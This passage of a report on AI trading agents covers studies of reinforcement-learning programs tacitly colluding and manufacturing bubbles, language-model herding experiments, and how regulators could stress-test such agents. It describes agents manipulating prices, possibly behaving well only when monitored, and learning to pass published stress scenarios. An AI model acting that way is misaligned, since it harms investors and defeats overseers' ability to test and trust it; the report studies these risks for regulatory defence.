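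When Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more aggressively for a round, it made more money at the other's expense. The other program didn't react, and the first went back to its cautious orders. They call this collusion through "artificial stupidity", and the price-trigger version collusion through "artificial intelligence".

In both cases, they found that collusion reduced liquidity and made prices less informative. They show the size of these effects only in charts, but it can be roughly estimated from the formulas for the two-speculator market. They measure informativeness as the variance of the speculators' orders divided by the variance of the noise traders' orders. A perfect cartel cuts each order by a quarter, which lowers this measure by 44%.

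The speculators' profits came from other participants. In the low-noise market, each program made about 54 per round in the model's units, and the investors who ignored news lost about 108. In the high-noise market, the programs made about the same, while those investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20.

Collusion generally weakened as the number of speculators rose from two to nine, so it is more of a worry in markets with a few dominant trading firms than among thousands of retail agents. Colluding agents trade too little, whereas the crowded agents in the fifty-copy example trade too much.

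### Agents that plan ahead

The Q-learning programs in the first study react to the last round. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a follow-up by the same three researchers, in which the programs also have a planning module that predicts how today's trades will change tomorrow's market. Besides momentum traders, the new market contains arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but have limited resources.

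The planning programs learned to create bubbles. After good news they bought together and pushed the price above the asset's true value. The momentum traders then bought, and the programs sold to them. The programs could also push a price too low and then buy.

This is hard to coordinate. Suppose news raises a share's value from $100 to $102. Two speculators agree on when to sell, then buy until the price reaches $103, and momentum traders push it to $106. The speculators' sales will lower the price, so the first to sell gets close to $106 and the other gets less. Each therefore has a reason to sell before the agreed moment. If both expect this, the plan may collapse before a bubble forms.

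The threat of punishment is also weak, because without a large bubble there is little future profit to take away. When momentum trading was strong, the programs overcame both problems by settling on a more complex set of price triggers, again without communicating.

A single learned policy might exploit momentum traders, but several independently trained policies can also do it together. A firm that tested its policy alone might therefore see no manipulation, because the policy couldn't push the price far enough on its own.

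Goldstein argues that regulators should worry about this more than about the first result, since it makes prices more volatile as well as less informative. However, the follow-up market is also stylised. It shows that planning agents can learn to manipulate traders who follow a fixed rule, but real momentum traders might change their rule after losing money a few times, and real arbitrageurs might have more money to bet against the bubble.

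### How much weight can the collusion results bear?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", arguing that it means having a secret agreement and that the programs had no agreement and no intent. Dou and colleagues instead count an outcome as collusive if the traders earn more than they would by competing and each could make a short-term gain at the others' expense by trading differently.

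The objection is stronger for the noisy market, where neither program responds to the other. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers might not call this collusion. Investors lose money either way, but the distinction matters for regulation because a rule against punishing competitors wouldn't apply to programs that are merely too cautious.

The narrow range of order sizes is a less obvious problem. The programs choose from 15 sizes, running from slightly below the cartel's order to slightly above the competitive one, and the largest is only about 41% bigger than the smallest. Under the paper's formulas, two programs that picked from these sizes at random would each make about 53 per round. The trained programs made about 54, while competing speculators would make about 49 and a perfect cartel about 55. So most of the trained programs' extra profit over competing speculators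 could come from the narrow range of sizes.

The narrow menu of orders doesn't account for the price-trigger result, because the programs without access to past prices used the same kind of menu and earned no extra profit. The menu matters more in the noisy market, where there is no punishment to observe. A much wider menu, including very large orders and no trade at all, would better test whether the programs learn to be cautious.

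Training also took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At one round per second during American trading hours, that would take about three to 8,500 years. Dou and colleagues note that firms often train trading programs in simulators before using them live, which would avoid the wait. But the two programs in each session had learned together, whereas rival firms would train theirs separately, and a program that has learned to cooperate with one opponent may not cooperate with one it hasn't trained with.

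The trading programs also all used the same algorithm with the same settings. In the March 2025 draft of the paper, Dou and colleagues explain that this helps collusion but isn't strictly necessary. They suggest that real firms might stick to similar basic algorithms because a better one would start an arms race that destroyed everyone's profits. That seems optimistic about the firms' self-restraint, since they already spend heavily to be slightly faster than their rivals, even though they would all save money if nobody did.

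The main results held when the market maker also used Q-learning and across a broad range of learning settings, but all these tests used variations of the same market.

Wang, Ventre and Polukarov trained several market makers by reinforcement learning and found that they competed without colluding. One market maker explicitly aimed to reduce its opponent's profit, and it won business by quoting narrower spreads. An agent with that goal has no reason to collude, so this result doesn't contradict Dou and colleagues, but it does show that the outcome depends on what the designers reward. This market was also stylised, and they studied competition between quotes, not the impact of a large order.

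A firm or regulator can reuse the most convincing parts of Dou and colleagues' method in a more realistic simulator, without having to decide what an algorithm intended. They could force one trained agent to trade more aggressively for a short time and check whether the others retaliate. They could also retrain the agents without access to past prices and see whether profits fall.

### Do language models follow the crowd?

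Large language models can start trading without billions of rounds of training, and many investors may use the same few models. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee tested whether such models imitate other traders. They repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino (2009) had run with 32 finance professionals.

In the first version, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader gets a private signal, white for 100 or blue for 0, that is right 70% of the time. The trader also sees the current price and everyone's past trades. Before learning the colour of their signal, each trader says what they would do for either colour. The experimenters then pick one trader to act, and a computerised market maker updates the price.

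Asking traders what they would do on each colour can reveal imitation. A trader who would buy on white and sell on blue is using the signal, while one who would buy on either colour after most others have bought is following the crowd. Hansen and Lee use "herding" only for following the crowd, so their results don't cover traders who take the same side because they saw the same news.

In the second version, there is only a 15% chance that anything has happened to the asset. If nothing has, it is worth 50 and everyone trades at random. Traders with a signal know that something has happened, but the market maker doesn't, so the price reacts too slowly to their trades. Traders can then profit by following earlier traders and ignoring their own signals.

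Hansen and Lee used four models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. The table compares the models' average results with those of the professionals. It leaves out errors and a few decisions the researchers couldn't classify.

| Decision | Professionals, event certain | Models, event certain | Professionals, event uncertain | Models, event uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
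| Buy on white, sell on blue | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow one colour, don't trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Follow the crowd on either colour | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Go against the crowd on either colour | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Never trade | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |

The models herded less than the professionals in both versions. But the professionals didn't herd much either, and the two groups differed more in how often they chose not to trade. The models also differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. When the event was certain, Llama 3 used its signal properly 98% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 37%.

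Hansen and Lee conclude that AI traders could make markets less prone to bubbles caused by imitation, but the models avoided herding partly because they reasoned badly. In the uncertain version, following the crowd would have been the most profitable choice in about 37% of the models' decisions, but they never did.

In one case, four of the six previous traders had bought, one had sold and one had not traded. The price was about 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated that the asset was worth 70 after a white signal and 30 after a blue one, so it would buy on white and sell on blue. It had ignored the information in the earlier purchases. With that information included, the asset was worth 96 on white and 83 on blue, so the model should have bought either way.

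When Hansen and Lee prompted the models to make optimal decisions, profitable herding rose from zero to 47% of decisions. The average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15, and its standard deviation more than doubled. Any firm that trades with a model has a strong incentive to prompt it this way. The four models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and a more capable model might work out the better strategy without being told. So it would be unwise to rely on AI traders to ignore the crowd.

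The models were also sensitive to labels. They used their signals properly 99% of the time when green meant good news and red meant bad, but only 51% of the time when the colours were reversed. In a quarter of decisions with the reversed colours, they bought on bad news and sold on good. A confusing label in a data feed could therefore lead many copies of a model to make the same mistake.

Hansen and Lee's market is also stylised. People trade one at a time and a formula sets the price, so the experiment measures their decisions, not market impact.

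### Shared news can have the same effect as imitation

Each trader in the experiment received a separate signal, but fifty copies of a language model that read the same news article effectively receive one. They can therefore all buy even if they ignore each other.

Suppose the fifty agents that each trade 0.1% of the daily volume receive good news, and each independently reads it correctly 70% of the time. On average, 35 buy and 15 sell. Their net purchase is 2% of the daily volume, which moves the price by about 14 bp. If they share a single reading, they all trade the same way and move the price by 22 bp, and 30% of the time that move is in the wrong direction.

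Real copies would fall somewhere in between, because language models' answers vary and users give them different instructions. Nobody can work out the right figure from Hansen and Lee's herding rates. A better experiment would give many copies the same news and record how often their orders agree.

Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025) comes closer to simulating a real exchange. Its language models trade through an order book that keeps unfilled orders from one round to the next and can fill an order in part. Some are prompted to act as value investors and others as momentum traders or market makers. The models mostly stuck to these roles, and the market produced familiar patterns, including bubbles and prices that reacted too slowly to information.

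Since the models follow their instructions consistently, similar prompts can lead to similar trades. An investor who wants a cautious value strategy may write much the same prompt as thousands of others. The study is more relevant to crowding than an experiment that sets prices with a formula, because simultaneous orders can use up the orders waiting in the book. But Lopez-Lira didn't compare the market impact of the models' trades with that of real trades. The order book makes the mechanical part of impact more realistic, but the part that comes from other traders' reactions still depends on how the other language models respond.

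## Which parts of regulators' stress testing carry over to AI traders?

Regulators can reuse several parts of their stress tests on AI traders. They can give every agent the same scenario, repeat it after participants have learned what the others did, and check the results against an independent model. The yearly timetable, the long horizon and the usual remedy of requiring more capital fit much worse. A regulator can also watch how a trained agent responds to a simulated crisis, whereas it has to ask a fund manager what they would do. This works only if the firm hands over the version of the agent it actually uses.

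Here, a stress test means an assessment of how a firm or a whole financial system would fare under a severe but plausible shock. It is different from the yearly RTS 6 test of a trading firm's own systems.

### How a bank stress test works

Today's American tests grew out of one that regulators ran on the 19 largest bank holding companies in early 2009, during the financial crisis. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), described that test in a September 2025 speech on the website of the Federal Reserve (2025). Later tests follow much the same steps:

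1. The regulator writes a scenario. For 2026, American unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices by 39%, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026).
2. Models turn the scenario into losses for each bank. In the 2014 test, the average loss rate was 15.6% on credit cards and 4.6% on first mortgages, according to Glasserman and Tangirala's *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (2015). At those rates, a bank with $100 billion of each would lose about $20 billion.
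3. The regulator subtracts the losses from the bank's capital, adds its expected income, and checks that what remains stays above a minimum. This is the pass mark.
4. A bank that falls short has to raise capital or pay less to its shareholders. Even for banks that pass, the Federal Reserve uses the results to help set capital requirements.

Suppose a bank's capital equals 12% of its risk-weighted assets and the imaginary recession lowers it to 8%. The bank passes, because the American minimum is 4.5%. But it must also hold a buffer roughly equal to the four points it lost, so its total requirement becomes about 8.5%. The biggest banks all passed in June 2026, according to Law360's *Big Banks Clear Fed Stress Tests Amid Capital Rule Overhaul*.

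In a standard bank stress test, the scenario fixes every price in advance, and the regulator applies it to each bank separately. Even if ten banks would respond by selling off the same bonds, the price of those bonds falls no further than the scenario specifies. Market replay also leaves out the effect of participants' own trades on prices.

### An exercise in which firms learned of each other's reactions

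The Bank of England tried to include those reactions in its system-wide exploratory scenario, launched in June 2023. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade. The Bank also talked to about 20 others. In its final report, the Bank of England (2024) calls the exercise the first of its kind in the world and stresses that it wasn't testing whether individual firms would survive.

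The shock was a sudden geopolitical crisis lasting ten business days. Yields on British government bonds (gilts) rose by 115 basis points, and the extra yield that investors demand on sterling corporate bonds rose by 130 basis points. A mid-sized hedge fund defaulted. The firms received a day-by-day story and price paths for about 40 market variables.

In the first round, which began in November 2023, each firm estimated the damage and explained how it would respond. The Bank added up the answers, scaled them to the size of the whole market, and looked for places where firms' expectations conflicted. In the second round, the Bank told firms what it had found and made the scenario harsher, with a bigger fall in corporate bonds, tighter lending and scarcer hedges. It then asked how their answers would change.

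Sterling corporate bonds came off worst, through a chain of individually sensible decisions:

- Rising yields caused losses at the funds that pension schemes use to hedge their future payments, often with borrowed money.
- These funds had to hand over collateral to their lenders, so they asked the pension schemes for about £16.5 billion to rebuild their reserves.
- The pension schemes raised much of that money by selling corporate bonds, directly or through other funds. Many followed pre-agreed instructions to sell whatever the price.
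- Counting insurers and others, sell orders for sterling corporate bonds reached about £7.5 billion. Banks were willing to take about £4 billion onto their books, in a market that normally trades about £1 billion a day.

The Bank concluded that prices would have to fall rapidly before enough buyers appeared.

The exercise also showed that firms had made plans that couldn't all work. More than half of the fund managers saw extra repo (short-term borrowing against bonds) as a way to raise cash. Over a third of those managers had at least one fund that every bank in the exercise would have refused. The banks had the money to lend but were worried about who might default next. A fund testing itself alone would have assumed that the loan was available, and would have passed its test.

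The results depended heavily on the firms' positions on 31 October 2023. Hedge funds were net lenders in the gilt repo market that day, but a year later they were borrowing about £50 billion. With those later positions, a 10% cut in banks' lending to hedge funds could have caused up to £5 billion of extra gilt sales, more than doubling the total in the exercise.

The Bank found no evidence that falling corporate bond prices would set off significant further sales. That is reassuring, but two rounds can miss a chain reaction. Suppose bad news pushes a share down by 200 bp, and traders have automatic instructions to sell if the fall gets too large. Using the square-root law from earlier, with Y at 0.5 and daily volatility of 200 bp:

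| Round | Fall the traders are told about | Total they would sell (% of daily volume) | Resulting fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 bp | 1% | 210 bp |
| 2 | 210 bp | 4% | 220 bp |
| 3 | 220 bp | 9% | 230 bp |
| 4 | 230 bp | 9% | 230 bp |

An exercise that stopped after two rounds would show 20 bp of extra selling pressure when the true figure is 30 bp. Each round takes 50 firms several months, but programs could complete hundreds in an afternoon.

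### Working backwards, and getting a second opinion

A reverse stress test starts with a failure, such as a bank running out of capital, and looks for shocks that could cause it, whereas an ordinary stress test estimates the damage from a chosen shock. Working backwards can reveal shocks that scenario writers would miss because they tend to think of the last crisis.

The Bank's exercise included a similar calculation. Gilt sales used up 70% of the amount that banks would buy before charging more for the service. Working backwards from the point where banks reached that limit, the Bank found that another £0.5 billion of sales of long-dated gilts, or £1 billion to £1.5 billion of medium-dated ones, would have been enough to reach it. These amounts are tiny for the gilt market, so the finding that the market coped was much more fragile than it looked.

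The same approach works for AI traders. In the earlier example, each copy of an agent trades 0.1% of a share's daily volume. Pushing the price down by 30 bp would take sales of 9% of the daily volume, so 90 copies would have to sell. The regulator then has to find news or a price pattern that would make them all sell at once. This is much harder, but a computer can do the searching.

Regulators also check their main models against separately built ones, called challenger models. American banks have had to publish their own loss projections for the Fed's scenarios, letting outsiders compare them with the Fed's projections. The Bank of England used an internal model to check whether firms' answers made sense.

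The result of a stress test can depend heavily on the choice of model. The Financial Services Forum, an American banking industry group, describes a study by Kupiec that ran six stress-test models on 14 banks. Depending on the model, between zero and six banks fell short of capital, and the total shortfall ranged from nothing to over $900 billion. The Forum cautions that these were fairly simple models, so the Fed's may be much less uncertain.

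Simulated markets differ at least as much. Their estimates of how the same kind of order would affect AMD shares ranged from almost nothing to many times the realistic amount. A regulator that used only one simulator might ban a harmless agent or approve a dangerous one. Using a second would at least show the regulator that the result was uncertain.

### Banks learn to pass the test

Glasserman and Tangirala examined whether the Fed's stress test results were predictable. They compared projected losses by loan type for the 18 banks that took part every year from 2012 to 2014. The correlation was 0.96 between the 2012 and 2013 losses and 0.99 between the 2013 and 2014 losses. Trading losses were also predictable, even though trading portfolios change much faster than loan books. For the six banks with figures for all three years, the 2013 trading losses accounted for 87% of the variation in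 the 2014 ones.

These correlations exaggerate the problem somewhat, because a bank with ten times as many mortgages will lose roughly ten times as much on them every year, whatever the scenario. Loss rates, which remove the effect of size, were less predictable. Their correlation for 2013–14 was 0.74 across all types of loan, or 0.90 without one extreme value, and it was as low as 0.41 for second mortgages.

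Their comparison of two scenarios from the same year is more damning. In 2014 the Fed published results for an "adverse" and a "severely adverse" scenario. The second was close to a scaled-up version of the first, even though each specified 28 economic variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers, and the two could have hurt different banks in different ways. For a typical bank, the losses in one scenario were almost a straight-line function of the losses in the other, with an average R² of 0.96. Bank of America's loan losses were a little over 25% worse in the severely adverse scenario for every type of loan.

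Glasserman and Tangirala point out that the tests have become more predictable but real crises have not. They worry that banks will arrange their business to pass one particular test and create new risks that it doesn't measure. They suggest using many more scenarios, making them more varied, and including the effects that institutions have on one another. The Bank of England's exercise later included these effects.

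The danger of tailoring to the test is greater with a learned policy. A bank needs months or years to rearrange its loans to suit a test, and people have to decide to do it, whereas a trading firm can add a published scenario to its training data overnight. Suppose the official test is a 20% fall over ten days, and the firm penalises its policy for selling during that fall. Without anyone at the firm intending it, the policy may learn to hold its shares whenever the first day's prices match the official path, and still sell everything in an 18% fall that starts differently.

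### Should regulators publish their models?

American regulators have argued for the last two years about how much banks should know about stress tests in advance. In October 2025, the Fed proposed publishing each model's equations, variables and coefficients, along with its assumptions, limitations and alternatives, according to a Federal Reserve staff memo (2025).

Banking groups sued the Fed in December 2024 for more openness about its stress tests and a greater say in them. They argue that public scrutiny makes the models more accurate and lets banks plan their capital better. Their case is reasonable, because the test helps decide how much capital banks must hold, and Kupiec's results suggest that its outcome may depend on modelling choices the banks couldn't see or challenge.

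Barr disagreed. In a statement that the Federal Reserve (2025) published with the proposal, he warned that capital requirements would weaken and that banks would hold less capital above the required level and pay less attention to managing risk independently. He added that the Fed couldn't undo the disclosure if it was a mistake, unless the models changed a lot.

Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, argued that inviting public comment on the models was already making the tests stagnate. The Federal Reserve (2026) had just announced, in February, that it would leave banks' buffers unchanged until 2027, when it could use models that took the comments into account. It would still run a test in 2026, but would not use the results to update the buffers.

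*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed adopted the changes by six votes to one on 30 September 2026, despite Barr's objections. Each year the public will comment on the scenarios and on significant changes to the models. The Fed will also average each bank's results over two years, starting in 2028 according to a Chinese news report (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). Banks with large trading books will face two different market shocks every year, and the worse result will count, which is a small step towards the variety that Glasserman and Tangirala wanted.

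For AI traders, Barr's worry seems more serious than the banks' complaint. If a regulator published its simulator in advance, a firm could train its trading policy over millions of runs to exploit the simulator's flaws. But complete secrecy would also be a mistake, because simulated markets are often badly wrong about how much trades move prices, and outside experts are well placed to notice. A sensible compromise would be to publish the method and past scenarios, keep the next scenarios secret, and release each simulator only after its test is over and a new version is ready.

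### Jonathan Hall's proposals

In a May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, set out how regulators might test AI traders, specifically neural networks that choose and carry out their own trades. He was speaking for himself, about possible future agents that he didn't yet see in the market.

Hall worried that agents could make markets more efficient in normal times but more brittle in a crisis, because firms would settle on similar models. Hall also worried that an agent could learn that unstable markets offer the biggest profits, and so make a shock worse on purpose. This behaviour might appear only when a shock arrived.

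He wanted firms to test agents in multi-agent sandboxes, which are simulated markets with several agents. He also made three suggestions for stress tests.

The first was to create scenarios with adversarial techniques, which search for inputs that cause a neural network to make mistakes. His example was an image classifier that recognised a panda, then confidently called it a gibbon after researchers changed the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. A tiny change in market prices might similarly flip a trading agent from "buy" to "strong sell".

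Testing every combination of scenario variables is impractical, since even one high and one low value for each of the Fed's 28 variables would take about 268 million runs. An adversarial search instead starts with an ordinary scenario, makes small changes, keeps those that make the agent sell more, and repeats. This is in effect an automated reverse stress test. The regulator would have to limit it to plausible scenarios, because otherwise the search would turn up many disasters that could never happen.

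Hall's second suggestion was to study the agent's reaction function as well as its profits and solvency. The reaction function is how the agent's actions depend on what happens in the market. Suppose an agent sells 5% of its shares if the price falls by 1%, 10% if it falls by 2%, and 60% if it falls by 3%. In a crash, this agent might lose less than its rivals because it gets out early. It would then do well on a test of the firm's losses, although its rush to sell is what a regulator should worry about.

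Finally, he wanted testing to continue after launch. A network can lose old behaviour when it learns from new data, and other agents can change what it learns. One good result is therefore weak evidence of how the agent will behave six months later.

Hall also suggested training agents to follow the regulators' rule book, and then testing whether they value compliance itself or just avoid getting caught. He didn't explain how to tell the difference. A tester could run the same scenario with and without signs that someone is monitoring the agent's orders. If the agent manipulates prices only when no one seems to be watching, that is fairly clear evidence that it just avoids getting caught. If it behaves well both times, it may have recognised the test.

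These are good ideas, but they still have to be built, and the sandbox will be the hardest. Whether an agent makes a crash worse depends on how far its sales push the price, which simulated markets currently get wrong. The parts that deal with the agent's own choices are more practical today, because a firm can learn that its agent sells 60% of its shares after a 3% fall without knowing how those sales would move the price.

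### What the Bank of England has done since

Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance, and recommended that the Bank and the FCA run AI-specific stress tests. In a letter dated 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected the accusation but agreed that stress tests would be valuable.

According to the letter, the Bank is studying how different scenarios for AI investment and adoption could affect the economy and financial markets. It is also working to add AI to the tests of how financial firms cope with cyberattacks and other disruption. With foreign partners, it is developing simulations to learn when AI trading agents would herd and whether changing their objectives could help. Only the simulations concern how an agent trades, and the letter doesn't commit the Bank to a dedicated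 test of firms' own trading agents.

That may be reasonable for now. The Financial Policy Committee judged in April that firms weren't yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, though it expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly. It also asked the Bank and the FCA for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. Bruce (2026) reported in *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* that, when Parliament published the letter, the Treasury Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said the Bank was dealing with the problem "to some extent". She was much more critical of the Treasury.

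In the June speech cited earlier, Breeden linked this work to the system-wide exercise. She said AI makes multi-round simulations more important and should change how the Bank runs them. She raised the possibility of a "digital twin" of the financial system, a simulation that would show how its participants affect each other. She also asked whether markets need a kill switch that could limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. A single firm's kill switch wouldn't help much if many firms were using the same faulty model.

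The Bank has been building some of the necessary skills. Risk.net's *Bank of England mustering unit to model system-wide stresses* reports that, after the system-wide exercise, the Bank began setting up a permanent team of about six to ten people, whose first job would be to build agent-based models.

The simulation work with foreign partners is called Project Logos. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched it on 4 June 2026 with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers and decide how to divide money among investments. The researchers will compare them with managers that follow fixed rules under the same controlled conditions. This should help show which behaviour comes from the language models and which comes from the market's design.

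The poster for BIS's *Project Logos* lists five aims:

- observe how the agents behave in something like a market;
- compare them with rule-based agents;
- find out what makes their decisions correlated;
- see whether they amplify shocks;
- test ways of changing their behaviour.

The partners plan to produce a working prototype and a report. BIS lists the project as ongoing, and its description includes no results.

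Logos is about which investments an agent chooses, not how its orders move prices. It will be important to know if the language models all sell the same fund after the same headline, but estimating the resulting price fall in basis points still requires a realistic model of price impact. The results will also date quickly, because newer language models may behave differently from those in the experiment. BIS wants later work to build on the simulator, which may prove more valuable than the first findings.

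### Feature by feature

| Feature | In regulators' tests today | With AI traders | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scenario | Every firm gets the same shock | Every agent gets the same prices and news, in many variants | Yes |
| Repeated rounds | Two rounds over about a year | Repeat until the agents' orders stop changing | Yes, and it works better |
| Independent models | The regulator checks firms' answers with its own model | Run the agents in a second, different kind of simulator | Yes |
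| Reverse stress test | Experts work back from a failure | A computer searches for the smallest shock that sets off heavy selling | Yes |
| Published models and scenarios | Banks can study them before the test | Firms could train on them | Only after the test |
| Pass mark | A minimum level of capital | No accepted equivalent | Needs a replacement |
| Remedy | More capital | Smaller limits, retraining or withdrawal | Badly |
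| Timing | Once a year | After every important change | Badly |
| Horizon | Nine quarters, or ten days in the Bank's exercise | Anything from microseconds to months | Badly for fast traders |
| Finding out how participants react | Ask them | Run the agent | Replaced by something better |

Shared scenarios need the least adaptation. The Bank of England gave its firms a written story as well as a set of prices, and a language model could read that story without changes. But the 2023 scenario is public and may be in the training data of newer models, so regulators would have to write new scenarios.

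Capital is a poor remedy because it protects the firm and does little for the market. If an agent dumps shares worth 4% of the daily volume, it pushes the price down by about 20 bp whether its owner has $100 million of capital or $200 million. More capital helps if the firm would otherwise have to sell to repay its lenders, but in the Bank's exercise, some firms sold as a precaution while far from their limits. Private investors who connect an agent to a Robinhood account also have no capital requirement that regulators could raise.

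Barr has proposed separating banks' stress-test results from their binding capital requirements, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*. Regulators could then use the tests to find weaknesses without having to turn each one into a number. This approach would suit AI traders better, since the response to a weakness in a trading agent might be a smaller order limit or a ban on running that version.

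What should count as failing is less obvious. A regulator could cap the share of holdings an agent may sell during a crash, but some selling is legitimate, and an agent that never sells could bankrupt its owner. A bigger difficulty is that agents may fail only as a group, like the fifty copies in the earlier example, and grading each agent separately would not reveal this. The Bank avoided this problem in its own exercise by looking for weaknesses in the system instead of grading firms.

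The yearly timetable is too slow for a trading policy that changes often. Under the Fed's October 2025 proposal, the draft scenarios would appear by 15 October and the final ones by 15 February, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025). A policy retrained after every trading day would change about 80 times between those dates. A regulator could instead require a short automated test after every material change and still run the large shared exercise once a year.

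The horizon is a worse fit for some agents than for others. Knight Capital's failure took less than an hour, so a scenario with one set of prices per day would have missed it entirely. But a ten-day scenario could, with little adjustment, test an AI portfolio manager that trades once a day, like those in Project Logos.

### Running the agent instead of asking its owner

People are not very good at predicting what will happen in a crisis. In the Bank's exercise, firms that trade through clearing houses had to estimate how much extra collateral the clearing houses would demand, and the typical estimate was nine times the clearing houses' own. Fund managers were too optimistic about repo, expecting loans that the banks wouldn't give them. Nobody can check whether the firms were better at predicting their own behaviour, because the crisis never happened.

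A regulator can show a trained agent the crisis and record its orders instead of relying on such predictions. It can then change one detail and run the test again. A language model may give different answers each time, but the regulator can repeat each test enough times to see the spread.

Someone at the firm can still cut an agent's limits or switch it off, and many owners would probably do so in a crash. If they all switched off their market-making agents at once, far fewer orders would be left to trade against, which could make the crash worse. Running the agents wouldn't show when their owners would step in, so the regulator would still have to ask the owners and could then add their answers to the simulation.

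The test is also useless if the firm submits the wrong version. A language-model agent's behaviour depends on its instructions, data feeds, trading limits, stored notes and tools as well as its neural network, so a regulator would need all of these. Firms will be reluctant to hand over what may be their most valuable trade secret. Many couldn't hand over the model anyway, because they rent it from an AI company that doesn't share it and may update it.

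For slower agents, the regulator could get around this by sending each firm the state of the simulated market and letting the firm run its own agent, so the agents never leave the firms. The regulator would collect the orders, update the prices, and send out the next round. This is the Bank's exercise with programs answering the questions. The regulator would still need to check that each firm had used its live agent. It could ask the firm to rerun the agent on a few random moments from last week's real market, then compare the results with the orders the firm actually sent.

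## How can a simulated result be checked with small live trades?

A firm can check a simulator by recording how far it predicts the agent's orders will move the price, letting the agent trade for real under tight limits, and comparing the predicted impact with the actual impact before raising the limits. The method is sound but slow, because other causes may move a share's price by 100 basis points over a few hours, which easily hides an impact of 10 basis points. The firm may need thousands of orders to learn whether the prediction was right, and even then the result applies only to orders of similar size in similar conditions.

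### Forecast first, then trade

The forecast has to come first because simulators are so adjustable. A firm that has already seen the live results can probably find settings that match them. A fair test would go as follows:

1. Freeze the agent and the simulator.
2. Run the simulator with and without each kind of order the agent will send, and record the predicted impact in basis points, with a margin of error.
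3. Decide how many live orders to send, when to compare the results, and how large an error would count as failure.
4. Let the agent trade under limits, which European firms must set before launch anyway.
5. Compare the measured impact with the forecast, and only then change the limits.

The European Commission's RTS 6 requires firms to record every material change to their trading software, including who made it and who approved it. The forecast could go in the same file, where the trading team can't revise it without anyone noticing.

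If the forecast fails, the firm can use the live trades to recalibrate the simulator, but it then needs new trades to test the new version.

The margin of error needs testing too. In *Market Impact Estimation via Causal Foundation Models*, Thumm and Chen (2026) trained a neural network in an invented market to predict the price after an order. The ranges it gave should have contained the actual price 80% of the time. They contained it 77% to 82% of the time in the invented market, but only 32% in the ABIDES simulator and about half the time around bursts of trading in real crypto and Nasdaq markets. Recalibrating the network on other ABIDES runs raised the ABIDES figure to 82%, but made the ranges about four times as wide.

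### Measuring the impact of a live order

The usual measure is the arrival-price shortfall, the gap between the average price the agent pays and the midprice when it started buying. If the midprice was $100.00 and the agent paid $100.09 on average, the shortfall is 9 bp. Part of that is fees and the bid-ask spread, so the firm has to subtract them or include them in the forecast. The forecast must also be for this average cost, not the final price move. In the earlier example, the final move was 10 bp and the average was 6.7 bp.

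Unfinished orders can distort the result. If the agent gives up whenever the price moves against it, the most expensive orders will be missing from the results or look smaller than they were. The firm should count every order the agent set out to complete, and value the unfilled part at the price when the agent gave up.

News causes an error that is harder to remove. Suppose an agent buys after reading good news. Its order pushes the price up by 10 bp, and the news pushes it up by another 5 bp. The firm measures an impact of 15 bp, and collecting more orders makes that estimate more precise but leaves it too high. Thumm and Chen created an artificial market in which hidden information could affect both orders and prices, and they varied the strength of those effects. At the strongest setting, the standard regression overstated impact by about 68%. With the information's direct effect on prices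 switched off, the regression understated impact by 43%, because it treated brief fluctuations in trading like a sustained order.

Randomised timing removes the bias from news. Each time the agent decides to buy, a coin toss determines whether it starts at once or waits two hours. Suppose its orders take less than two hours to complete, and in the two hours after the decision the price rises by an average of 15 bp when it starts at once and 5 bp when it waits. The impact is the 10 bp difference. The drawback is that the agent loses some of the value of its news on the half of its orders that it delays.

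A firm can also randomise which trader or algorithm gets the order. In 2016, the hedge fund AHL randomly assigned real orders in ten stock-index futures markets to a human trader or an algorithm. Bojinov and Shephard (2017) analysed the roughly 2,270 orders in *Time series experiments and causal estimands*. One method was about 1.1 bp cheaper, but AHL didn't reveal whether it was the human or the algorithm. Chance alone would produce such a gap about 1% of the time, though the difference was clear in only two of the ten individual markets.

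This kind of experiment shows which method is cheaper, which may be all the firm needs to know, but it doesn't isolate market impact. The cheaper method at AHL was also slower, so it may have saved money by waiting for better prices rather than by moving the market less.

Random delays cost money, so firms want to learn as much as possible from a few of them. *Getting More for Less* (Webster and Westray, 2025) proposes combining a small experiment with the firm's ordinary trades. The firm fits an impact model to its ordinary trades, with a penalty that restrains the model's estimates, and uses the experiment only to choose the strength of the penalty. In *Exploiting causal biases in market impact models*, Westray explains that this takes less experimental data because the best penalty is more stable over time than the estimates.

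### How many orders does it take?

Suppose the agent buys 1% of a stock's daily volume over a quarter of the trading day. With a daily volatility of 200 basis points (bp), the price moves at random by about 200 × √0.25 = 100 bp over that period. The simulator predicts an impact of 10 bp.

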